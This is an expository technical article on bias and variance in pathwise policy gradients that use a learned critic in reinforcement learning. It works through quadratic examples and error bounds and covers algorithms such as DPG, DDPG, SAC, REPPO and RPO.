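# Bias and variance in pathwise policy gradients through a learned critic

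## What is a policy gradient through a learned critic?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many of its algorithms are policy gradient methods. These represent the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, as a function with adjustable parameters, estimate how small changes to the parameters would affect the expected reward, and adjust them to increase it. One way to get that estimate is to train a second function, the critic, to predict the long-run reward of an action, and then differentiate the prediction with respect to the action. Several standard algorithms for controlling robots and simulated bodies work this way. The resulting gradient usually varies much less than gradients estimated in other ways, but it may be wrong because the critic's predictions may be wrong.

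### States, actions and long-run reward

A robot arm with one motorised joint has to swing to a target angle and stay there. Many times a second, its controller reads the *state* $s$ (the joint's angle and speed) and chooses an *action* $a$ (a torque, positive in one direction and negative in the other). The controller then receives a *reward* $r$, such as minus the distance to the target, and the arm moves into its next state. The next state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Problems of this form are called Markov decision processes. Treatments such as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) often assume, for simplicity, that the controller can observe the whole state.

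The *policy*, or actor, maps states to actions, and its parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. A deterministic policy gives one torque for each state, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ over torques. For continuous actions, a stochastic policy is usually a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation the network outputs (Lehmann, 2024, *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

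Rewards that arrive later count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so that with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The discounted sum of rewards along one run is the return, and the policy's performance $J$ is the expected return:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

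The *Q-function* of a policy is the same expectation with the first state and action fixed:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{first state } s,\ \text{first action } a\,\big]$$

For the arm, it is the expected discounted reward from applying torque $a$ right now and following the policy ever after.

With only a handful of possible actions, an agent that knew $Q^\pi$ could compare them all and take the best. Torques are continuous, so the agent can't compare every value. Using a few fixed settings doesn't solve the problem. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that a seven-joint arm with only three settings per joint already has $3^7 = 2187$ possible actions, and fine control needs far more settings. Searching the continuous space for the best action at every time step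 is too slow when a large network represents $Q$. A gradient avoids this search by giving the policy a direction in which to shift its torque.

### Two formulas for the same gradient

There are two standard ways to write the gradient of $J$. The first is the *score-function* form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a}\left[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\right]$$

The second is the *pathwise* form, for a policy that produces its action as $a = f_\theta(s,\epsilon)$ from the state and some independent noise $\epsilon$:

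$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=f_\theta(s,\epsilon)}\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s,\epsilon)\,\right]$$

The score-function and pathwise forms of the policy gradient both take an expectation over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted. The score-function form multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by the action's value. The pathwise form instead uses the action-gradient, which is the slope of the value with respect to the action, and multiplies it by the derivative of the action with respect to the policy's parameters.

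The score-function form uses the identity $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$ to write the gradient as an expectation, which can be estimated by averaging samples. The agent tries a torque, sees how well it did, and makes that torque more probable in proportion to the result. The method doesn't need the derivative of $Q$, so it also works for discrete actions and for rewards that can't be differentiated. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the estimator to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on the design of stable nuclear reactors. Williams published the reinforcement learning version, REINFORCE, in 1992. It uses the observed return in place of $Q$. The popular algorithms TRPO and PPO belong to the same family.

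The pathwise form needs a way to differentiate through a random choice. *Reparameterisation* supplies it by moving the randomness out of the policy's parameters. Instead of drawing a torque from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the program draws $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and computes

$$a = \mu_\theta(s) + \sigma_\theta(s)\,\epsilon$$

The torque has the same distribution as before, but for a given $\epsilon$ it is now a function of the mean and the standard deviation, with $da/d\mu = 1$ and $da/d\sigma = \epsilon$. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the critic's value with respect to both parameters. If more torque would be better at the sampled action, the mean goes up. The standard deviation goes up when the noise pushed the torque in the better direction, and down when it pushed the other way.

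A small example shows the two estimates at work. Suppose that in some state $Q(a) = -(a-3)^2$, so the best torque is 3, while the policy has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The true derivative of the expected value with respect to the mean is 2. For a Gaussian, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the action-gradient here is $-2(a-3)$. Two equal and opposite draws of the noise give:

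| Noise $\epsilon$ | Torque $a$ | $Q(a)$ | Score-function estimate | Pathwise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 4.5 | 3 |
| +1 | 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 1 |

Both columns average to 2. The single estimates differ, though, and one of the score-function estimates even has the wrong sign.

The *bias* of a gradient estimator is the gap between its average over many repetitions and the true gradient. Its *variance* is the spread of single estimates around their own average. In symbols, for an estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient,

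$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat g] - \nabla_\theta J, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\big\|^2$$

With the true $Q$, and under mild smoothness conditions, both estimators are unbiased, and the pathwise one has lower variance in most problems of this kind. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because they allow a guarantee that the optimisation converges, and low-variance ones because they permit larger steps and so faster learning. Averaging over more samples reduces the variance but not the bias.

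### The deterministic policy gradient theorem

Now let the noise shrink until $\sigma = 0$ and the torque is simply $\mu_\theta(s)$. The score-function form breaks down, since there is no longer a density whose logarithm one could differentiate. The pathwise form survives. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that for a deterministic policy

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\right]$$

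provided the derivatives exist. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) reads this as a chain rule, with the actor's Jacobian (the table of derivatives of each action dimension with respect to each parameter) on one side and the action-gradient on the other. Say that at the current torque $Q$ rises by 2 for each extra newton-metre, and that raising one particular weight by a unit adds 0.1 newton-metres. That state then contributes 0.2 to the gradient for that weight.

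What makes this a theorem and more than a plausible recipe is the effect of the policy on the states. A change of policy sends the arm through different angles and speeds, so one might expect the formula to need the derivative of the state distribution as well, which would be very hard to estimate. It does not, and the reason takes two lines. The value of a state under the policy is $V(s) = Q^\mu(s, \mu_\theta(s))$. Differentiating it with respect to $\theta$ gives

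$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta V(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later. Substituting it into itself over and over leaves the first term summed over all the states the policy goes on to visit, which is the theorem.

Silver and colleagues recount that, before this result, the common view was that a deterministic policy gradient either did not exist or required a model of the environment. They also showed that, for a wide class of policies, the ordinary stochastic gradient converges to the deterministic one as the policy's noise goes to zero. One practical drawback of a deterministic policy is that it always applies the same torque in the same state, so its data never include the effect of another torque in that state.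 The usual remedy is to gather data with a noisier policy while improving the noiseless one. This makes the learning *off-policy*, meaning that the data come from other or earlier policies; learning is *on-policy* when the current policy gathered the data.

### The critic takes the place of Q

Every formula so far contains $Q^\pi$, which is unknown. REINFORCE can use the return from an actual run instead, because that return is an unbiased sample of $Q^\pi$. The pathwise form needs the slope of $Q^\pi$ with respect to the action, but a run of the arm yields only a number. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) describes the reward function as a black box that returns values without gradients. The Q-function is even less accessible, the paper notes, because it is an expectation over the whole future, so the agent cannot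 query even its value directly. An engineer with a differentiable simulator could propagate derivatives back through the physics. When the dynamics are unknown or not differentiable, *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) explains that the action-gradients of a learned critic can replace those derivatives, for both deterministic and stochastic policies.

So the agent fits a critic $Q_w(s,a)$, a neural network with its own weights $w$, and differentiates that:

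$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=f_\theta(s,\epsilon)}\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s,\epsilon)\,\right]$$

The equals sign has become an approximation sign, and this is where the bias enters. Silver and colleagues warned in the original paper that the substituted gradient need not match the true one, "nor indeed will it necessarily be an ascent direction at all", though they also gave restrictive conditions under which the substitution does no harm. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, call the learned critic a surrogate model and its gradient a biased estimate. (The "surrogate objective" of TRPO and PPO is something else: a score-function objective built from ratios of new to old action probabilities, with no derivative through the action.)

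Score-function methods often use critics too, but only to supply a value that weights the log-probability. A pathwise method uses the critic's slope with respect to the action. *Value error* is the difference between $Q_w$ and the true Q-function, and *action-gradient error* is the difference between their slopes with respect to the action. A critic that is five units too high everywhere has a value error of five but no action-gradient error.

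### One turn of the training loop

The DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues is a simple example of the whole cycle. At each time step the actor produces a torque for the current state, the program adds exploration noise, and the motor applies the result. The program then stores the state, action, reward and next state in a *replay buffer*, a large memory of past transitions that discards its oldest entries when full.

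Next comes the critic. The program draws a random batch of stored transitions and computes for each a target

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q_{w'}\big(s', \mu_{\theta'}(s')\big)$$

which is the observed reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate of what follows. It then adjusts $w$ to shrink the squared difference between $Q_w(s,a)$ and $y$. This is *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. Suppose a transition brought a reward of −0.4 and the estimated value at the next state is −10. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is −10.3, and if the critic's current output is −9.8, the update pulls it down. The primes on $w'$ and $\theta'$ mark slow-moving copies of the two networks. Without them the critic would be chasing a target that shifts with every update, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without these copies went very poorly in many environments.

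The program updates the actor last, holding the critic's weights fixed. For each state in the same batch, it computes the torque the *current* actor would choose and the critic's slope at that torque. It then backpropagates the slope through the actor and adjusts the actor's weights slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The chosen torque generally differs from the one stored in the buffer, so the update may rely on the critic at actions the arm has never tried in that state. The program then repeats the cycle.

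Rewards are used only to train the critic, and the actor follows the critic's gradient towards a local maximum. The critic is not needed after training because the finished controller consists of the policy alone, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes.

### From DPG to REPPO

The idea of passing a value estimate's gradient into a policy is older than the theorem. Silver and colleagues cite NFQCA, a 2011 algorithm by Hafner and Riedmiller that used a very similar update with two neural networks. Of two further DeepMind papers in 2015, the first, DDPG, combined the deterministic gradient with deep networks, the replay buffer and slowly updated target networks, and solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with one set of hyperparameters. *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (Heess, Wayne and colleagues, 2015) used reparameterisation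 to extend the approach to stochastic policies. Its simplest variant, SVG(0), is the stochastic counterpart of the deterministic method and can learn how much noise the policy should have. Other variants also differentiate through a learned model of the environment.

TD3, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), trains two critics, builds the target from the lower of their two estimates, and updates the actor less often than the critics. SAC (soft actor-critic) keeps the policy stochastic and adds a reward bonus for its entropy, a measure of randomness. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) present SAC partly as an answer to DDPG, which they describe as hard to stabilise and sensitive to its settings. All of these algorithms normally use a replay buffer. REPPO, from Voelcker and colleagues (2025), drops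 the buffer and trains the critic only on fresh data from the current policy. They say this works only if the critic is highly accurate.

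## Why do pathwise gradients vary less than score-function gradients?

Suppose for now that the agent knows the true Q-function and can differentiate it. Both estimators then average to the true gradient and differ only in variance. When a robot arm with seven joints tries one set of torques, a score-function sample uses only the value of the whole set, so it takes averaging over many tries to separate the joints that helped from those that did harm. A pathwise sample uses the slope of Q with respect to each of the seven torques, so a single try gives a direction in which to adjust each one.

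### A quadratic example

An example with one state and one torque has $Q(a) = -(a-1)^2$, which is highest at $a = 1$, and a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu = 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$. The expected value of $Q$ is $-(\mu-1)^2 - \sigma^2$, so its true derivative with respect to the mean is $-2(\mu-1) = 2$. A sampled torque $a = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ differs from the best torque by $d + \sigma\epsilon$, where $d = \mu - 1 = -1$.

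The pathwise estimate is the slope at the sampled torque:

$$\hat g_{\text{path}} = -2(d + \sigma\epsilon), \qquad \text{variance} = 4\sigma^2 = 0.04$$

A typical sample misses the true gradient of 2 by about 0.2.

The score-function estimate multiplies the value by $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2 = \epsilon/\sigma$:

$$\hat g_{\text{score}} = -\frac{(d+\sigma\epsilon)^2\,\epsilon}{\sigma} = -\frac{d^2}{\sigma}\,\epsilon \;-\; 2d\,\epsilon^2 \;-\; \sigma\,\epsilon^3$$

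Odd powers of $\epsilon$ average to zero and $\epsilon^2$ averages to 1, so the mean is $-2d = 2$, as it should be. The variance also needs the averages of $\epsilon^4$ and $\epsilon^6$, which are 3 and 15. Squaring the estimate and averaging gives $d^4/\sigma^2 + 18d^2 + 15\sigma^2$, and subtracting the squared mean $4d^2$ leaves

$$\text{variance} = \frac{d^4}{\sigma^2} + 14d^2 + 15\sigma^2 = 100 + 14 + 0.15 \approx 114$$

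Since $Q$ is never positive in this example, the estimate is negative whenever the noise is positive. Half of all single-sample estimates therefore have the wrong sign.

Most of the variance comes from the term $-(d^2/\sigma)\epsilon$, which averages to zero and tells the agent nothing about the gradient. It arises because the value at the mean, $Q(\mu) = -d^2$, multiplies the noise in every sample. Subtracting a *baseline*, a number that doesn't depend on the action, can remove it. The subtraction leaves the average unchanged because the derivative of the log-probability itself averages to zero. With $Q(\mu)$ as the baseline,

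$$\hat g_{\text{base}} = -2d\,\epsilon^2 - \sigma\,\epsilon^3, \qquad \text{variance} = 8d^2 + 15\sigma^2 = 8.15$$

Nearly every sample now has the right sign, but the sizes still vary widely. The slope of 2 is multiplied by $\epsilon^2$, which averages 1 but may be 0.01 in one sample and 4 in the next. The best constant baseline, $Q(\mu) - 3\sigma^2$, only reduces the variance to $8d^2 + 6\sigma^2 = 8.06$. (Baselines that depend on the action can do better, and a later section covers them.) To match the accuracy of one pathwise sample, the agent needs about 204 score-function samples with the exact baseline, or about 2,850 without one.

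A real agent does not know $Q(\mu)$. *PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) describes a common substitute, the average return of the other samples in the batch. Leaving out each sample's own return keeps the estimate unbiased.

### Exploration noise and action dimensions

The gap depends heavily on $\sigma$. With the mean still one unit from the best torque, the single-sample variances are:

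| $\sigma$ | Pathwise | Score-function, no baseline | Score-function, baseline $Q(\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 114 | 8.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 10,014 | 8.00 |

As the policy becomes less random, the slope is nearly the same at every sampled torque, so the pathwise variance approaches zero. A score-function method estimates the slope from differences in value between torques that are now almost identical, and it divides those small differences by a small $\sigma$. The gap narrows when the mean reaches the best torque, where $d = 0$. The variance there is $4\sigma^2$ for the pathwise gradient and $15\sigma^2$ for the score-function gradient, with or without the baseline.

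Pathwise gradients also vary less in variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. Xu, Quiroz and colleagues (2018), in *Variance reduction properties of the reparameterization trick*, proved that the pathwise variance is lower when the fitted distribution is a Gaussian with independent dimensions and the function is quadratic. On a small logistic regression problem, where the function is only roughly quadratic, they measured variances of 32,459 for the score function and 0.06 for the pathwise estimator at $\sigma = 0.1$, and 229 and 7.76 at $\sigma = 2$.

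The gap widens as the number of action dimensions grows. Suppose the arm has seven joints, each one unit from its best torque, and $Q$ is the sum of seven quadratics like the one above. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the pathwise variance for each joint is still 0.04, because the slope for one torque does not depend on the others. The score-function variance for each joint rises from 8.15 to about 33 with the exact baseline, and from 114 to about 5,060 without it. This happens because the estimator multiplies the noise in each torque by the total value, which also varies with the noise in the other six. Mohamed and colleagues give the general rule that when the function is a sum of $D$ terms, the score-function variance grows in proportion to $D^2$. Terms that a parameter cannot influence still add to the variance of its score-function gradient, whereas differentiation removes them.

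### What smoothness guarantees

The variance of the pathwise gradient with respect to the mean is at most $L^2$, where $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant, which for a differentiable function is its steepest slope. The bound holds because every sample of this gradient is a slope of the function, so its length is at most $L$. The number of dimensions does not appear in this bound, and Mohamed and colleagues conclude that pathwise gradients can have low variance even in high-dimensional problems.

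A quadratic's slope is unbounded, but its curvature gives another bound on the variance. If the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of action and the noise is Gaussian, the pathwise gradient from a single sampled action has variance at most $M^2\sigma^2$. The quadratic example has $M = 2$, and its variance equals this bound, $4\sigma^2$.

Neither bound helps if the function is rough. Adding a tiny ripple to the example gives $Q(a) = -(a-1)^2 + 0.01\cos(1000a)$. The ripple changes the value by at most 0.01 and leaves the true gradient at 2, but its slope swings between −10 and 10. The pathwise variance rises from 0.04 to about 50, while the score-function variance with the exact baseline stays near 8.2. Mohamed and colleagues found the same reversal with cosines and sharply peaked exponentials. They point out that in machine learning the function often changes during training, so the better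 estimator may change too.

### Reusing old samples

So far every sample has come from the current policy. Fresh data are expensive, so PPO makes several updates from one batch, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that gathered the data. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each sample by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

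so that actions the new policy favours count for more.

The ratio $\rho$ averages 1 under the old policy, but it adds variance. If the two policies are Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\delta$ in each of $n$ dimensions, the variance of $\rho$ is $e^{n\delta^2/\sigma^2} - 1$. When the means differ by half a standard deviation in each dimension, this variance is 0.28 for one dimension, 4.8 for seven and 147 for twenty. In high dimensions, most ratios are close to zero and a few are enormous. Mohamed and colleagues show that the score-function estimator already has this problem, since it is the limit of importance sampling between two policies an infinitesimal step apart.

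PPO limits the problem by clipping. An action's advantage is its value minus a baseline. If the advantage is positive and the ratio has risen above a set limit, often 1.2, the sample stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens when the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below a lower limit, often 0.8. Clipping slows the policy's drift away from the data, which keeps most ratios moderate. It also adds some bias, because the dropped samples would have changed the average.

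A pathwise method with a critic, such as DDPG, doesn't need these ratios for its actions because it uses the critic's slope at the current policy's action.

### Jumps, stiffness and chaos

Contact between objects often makes the objective rough or discontinuous. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) examined this with simulators that supply exact derivatives of the physics, so critic error could not affect the comparison.

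A step function is the simplest reward for which the pathwise estimator fails. Suppose the reward is 1 if the torque reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the policy's mean torque is exactly at the threshold with $\sigma = 0.1$. Raising the mean increases the expected reward at a rate of about 4. But the reward's slope is zero on both sides of the step, so every pathwise sample is zero, and the estimator has no variance but the wrong value. The score-function estimator remains unbiased because it uses only the reward's values, not its slope.

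Many simulators replace such steps with steep ramps, which in theory makes the pathwise estimator unbiased again. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000 and about one sample in 250 lands on it, so the true variance is close to 4,000. But about two in three batches of 100 samples miss the ramp, and the agent then measures both the gradient and its variance as zero. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*. It makes the measured variance an unreliable guide for choosing between estimators.

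Stiffness and chaos can raise the pathwise variance even without a jump. In one task from Suh and colleagues, a block pushes another towards a goal through a contact modelled as a spring. Pathwise gradients did better than score-function gradients with a soft spring (stiffness 10) but worse with a hard one (stiffness 1,000). With a chaotic double pendulum, the pathwise variance overtook the score-function variance as the simulation grew longer. Suh and colleagues also bound the score-function variance by a quantity proportional to $Hn/\sigma^2$, where $H$ is the number of time steps and $n$ is the dimension of the noise at each step. This bound doesn't include the derivatives of the physics.

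The failures can affect the final policy as well as the speed of learning. In a tennis task with a 21-parameter policy, the pathwise learner still missed many balls after training, while the score-function learner returned balls from a range of starting positions.

One response is to mix the two estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its measured variance. In the quadratic example, the pathwise estimate would get 99.5% of the weight. Because of empirical bias, Suh and colleagues add a check that shifts weight to the score-function estimate when the two estimates differ too much.

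Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed that variance weighting alone fails near jumps. However, the disagreement check needed thresholds from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks. Their replacement compares the spread of the values with the spread of the slopes. If the values vary a lot and the slopes hardly vary, the samples probably lie on both sides of a jump, so the method uses only the score function. A single setting worked on all the tasks.

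They then tested the methods on three standard simulated bodies: a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". They made contacts stiffer than usual, by 50 times for the hopper and 10 times for the ant. Even so, plain variance weighting did as well as the method with the disagreement check, and computing the weights separately for each time step and action dimension gave the best results on both the hopper and the ant. Variance therefore seems to be a larger practical problem than bias on such benchmarks, although this evidence comes from only three tasks.

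### Long chains of derivatives

A pathwise gradient through a whole run passes through every time step. An early torque affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all these steps. If each step stretches a small disturbance by 10%, a hundred steps stretch it almost 14,000-fold, and the variance grows with the square of that factor. Metz, Freeman and Schoenholz (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace the problem to the eigenvalues of these Jacobians and find it in both recurrent neural networks and physics simulations.

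The problem also arises when the agent learns a model of the dynamics and differentiates through the model's predictions. Parmas and colleagues found that the gradients became so large and so random in direction that even millions of simulated runs would not have been enough to estimate them accurately, while score-function gradients using the same model were accurate with a few hundred. Their "total propagation" algorithm combines both kinds of gradient at each step of the backward pass, and sometimes improved on purely pathwise gradients by a factor of a million.

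Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out how fast the variance can grow. Their method predicts $h$ steps with a learned model and uses a critic for the rewards after that. With $N$ samples, and leaving out factors that depend on the discount, the variance is at most of the order of

$$\frac{h^4\, L_f^{4h}\, L_\pi^{4h}}{N}$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy, or 1 if the constant is smaller. If both constants are 1, the bound grows only as $h^4$. If either is larger, it grows exponentially.

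In their experiments with a simulated hopper and a two-legged walker, the measured variance did grow exponentially with $h$, and learning became unreliable at 15 steps for the hopper and 10 for the walker. They then applied spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value so that the layer cannot stretch its input. The variance fell sharply, and the agents could learn with the longer predictions. A smoother model fits abrupt contacts less well, so the gradients became more biased, but the returns still improved.

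### Shorter chains and reused slopes

Another remedy is to cut the chain. SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic), a 2022 algorithm for differentiable simulators, backpropagates through a short stretch of the run and uses a learned value function for the rest. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization*, observed that training could still collapse suddenly when the policy changed too much in one update. SHAC also discards its costly derivatives after a single update. Their algorithm, RPO, stores the action-gradients and reuses them. (RPO is unrelated to REPPO, which needs no differentiable simulator.)

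Suppose the old policy had mean 0 and $\sigma = 0.1$ and produced a torque of 0.15, so the noise was 1.5. After an update the mean is 0.05. RPO computes the noise that would make the new policy produce the same torque, which is 1.0, and backpropagates the stored slope through the new policy at that noise. It then multiplies the result by the importance ratio, about 1.87 here. This brings back the variance of importance sampling, so RPO drops any sample whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. Unlike PPO's clipping, this rule doesn't depend on the sign of the advantage, because a pathwise update moves an action along a slope and does not directly make the sampled action more or less probable. Clipping alone didn't keep training stable, so RPO also penalises the difference between the old and new policies.

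RPO had the highest average score on all five simulated tasks, but on four of them its lead over the best rival was within the spread between runs. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where RPO scored 15,674, compared with 14,569 for SHAC and 8,245 for PPO. RPO took 81 minutes on this task, while SHAC took 313 minutes and used four times as much data.

Other methods change different parts of the calculation. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes averaging the simulator's derivatives over several slightly perturbed copies of the simulation, so that no single contact dominates. *Gradient Informed Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the simulator's derivatives to shift the policy's actions within PPO, by an amount that depends on the derivatives' variance and bias.

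The chain disappears at $h = 0$, where Zhang and colleagues place DDPG and SAC. These algorithms differentiate only the critic and the policy, so the variance no longer depends on a product of Jacobians. But the critic's slope now has to capture an action's effect on the entire future. Zhang and colleagues' analysis therefore favours predicting more steps with the model when the critic's slopes are much less accurate than the model's.

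## Where does the bias come from?

The comparison of variances assumed an agent that can differentiate the true Q-function. A real agent differentiates a critic instead, but the differentiation doesn't cause the bias. With the same fixed critic, the score-function and pathwise formulas have the same average, so they have the same bias. However, only score-function methods can use observed returns in place of the critic.

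### The same critic gives the same average

Take one state, a smooth critic $Q_w(a)$ whose weights stay fixed, and a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and density $p(a)$. The slope of the density is $p'(a) = -\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q_w(a)\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right] = -\int Q_w(a)\,p'(a)\,da = \int Q_w'(a)\,p(a)\,da = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_w'(a)\big]$$

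The left-hand side is the average of the score-function estimate for the mean, and the right-hand side is that of the pathwise estimate. The middle step is integration by parts, which works as long as the critic does not grow faster than the Gaussian's tails decay. The identity also holds for a network of rectified linear units, because it has kinks but no jumps. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2024) uses a closely related result from Nesterov and Spokoiny, that one can compute the gradient of a function blurred by Gaussian noise from the function's values alone.

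Both formulas estimate the gradient of the critic's average value under the policy. For a given state, the bias is therefore

$$\text{bias} = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_w(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

with both functions inside the brackets held fixed. In words, it is the rate at which the average value error changes as the policy shifts its actions.

Suppose the true function is $Q(a) = -(a-1)^2$, the policy's mean is 0, and the critic has learned $Q(a) + 0.5a$. The true gradient is 2. Both formulas average to 2.5 if they use the critic, however many actions the agent samples. REINFORCE averages to 2 because it uses observed returns instead. Adding a critic only as a baseline doesn't change that average. PPO usually also uses its critic to estimate the later part of each return, which adds some bias. The pathwise formula can't replace the critic with observed returns,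 because it needs a slope with respect to the action and an observed return doesn't provide one.

### Value error and action-gradient error

A critic whose error doesn't vary with the action, such as one that is 100 too high everywhere, still gives the actor exactly the right update.

The opposite case is a critic equal to the true function plus $0.01\sin(1000a)$, a ripple like the one that raised the pathwise variance earlier. Few training procedures would detect value errors this small, but the slope error is $10\cos(1000a)$, which is up to five times the true gradient of 2. A deterministic policy does not reduce this error by averaging the slope over actions. At a torque of 0 the critic's slope is 12, and at a torque of 0.003 it is about −8.

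For a policy with noise $\sigma = 0.1$, the sampled torques spread across many periods of the ripple, so the slope errors cancel on average. The average slope error is $10\cos(1000\mu)$ multiplied by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2} = e^{-5000}$, which is effectively zero. The variance is still about 50 per sample, so the agent would need about 5,000 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

Averaging over the noise removes fine ripples but not errors about as wide as the noise itself. A ripple $c\sin(ka)$ can shift the average gradient most when $k = 1/\sigma$, by up to $0.61\,c/\sigma$. By the integration-by-parts identity, any value errors of at most $c$ can shift the average gradient for the mean by no more than about $0.8\,c/\sigma$. With $c = 0.01$, this bound is 0.08 at $\sigma = 0.1$, which is tolerable next to a gradient of 2, but it rises to 8 at $\sigma = 0.001$.

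Saglam and Kalogerias proved a bound of this kind for deterministic policies. They estimate the action-gradient from differences between the critic's values at slightly perturbed actions. If the perturbations have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $p$ action dimensions, the error of the policy gradient is at most

$$\frac{B\sqrt{p}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + G\sigma\right]$$

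where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square value error at the perturbed actions, $B$ limits how strongly the actor's output responds to its parameters, and $G$ limits how fast the true slope changes. The term $G\sigma$ is the price of blurring the true function. By the identity above, the average of the critic's slope over the same perturbations obeys the same bound. So an accurate value fit does constrain the slope, but only when averaged over a region, and the constraint weakens as the region shrinks.

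The agent also cannot check the slope by looking at the critic's fit to the data. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a function can pass through any finite set of values and have arbitrary slopes at every one of them. Suppose the arm has tried only torques that are multiples of 0.1. Adding $0.1\sin(10\pi a)$ to a critic leaves its value at all of those torques unchanged, but raises or lowers its slope at each one by about 3.14. Real networks tend towards smoother fits than this because of how they are built and trained, but the loss function does not enforce it.

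### A bound on the policy-gradient error

*How to Learn a Useful Critic?* turns the distinction into a theorem. For a deterministic policy $\pi_\theta$, let $\hat\nabla_\theta J$ be the policy gradient computed with a critic $\hat Q$ in place of $Q^\pi$. Then

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J - \hat\nabla_\theta J\big\| \;\le\; \frac{L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\Big\|\nabla_a\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\big)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big\|$$

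where $L_\pi$ is the most the action can change per unit change in the parameters, and the states follow the current policy's discounted distribution.

Putting the critic into the deterministic policy gradient theorem changes only the action-gradient, so the true and critic-based policy gradients differ by the average, over states, of the actor's Jacobian times the action-gradient error. The bound follows because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, the norm of the product is at most the product of the norms, and the Jacobian's norm is at most $L_\pi$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because discounted state visits sum to that number.

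Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, a parameter moves the torque by at most 0.1 newton-metres per unit, and the critic's slope is wrong by 0.5 in every state. The bound is $0.1 \times 100 \times 0.5 = 5$. The true gradient has the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. If the true slope is 2 everywhere and the parameter always moves the torque by the full 0.1, the true gradient is $0.1 \times 100 \times 2 = 20$, so the relative error is at most a quarter.

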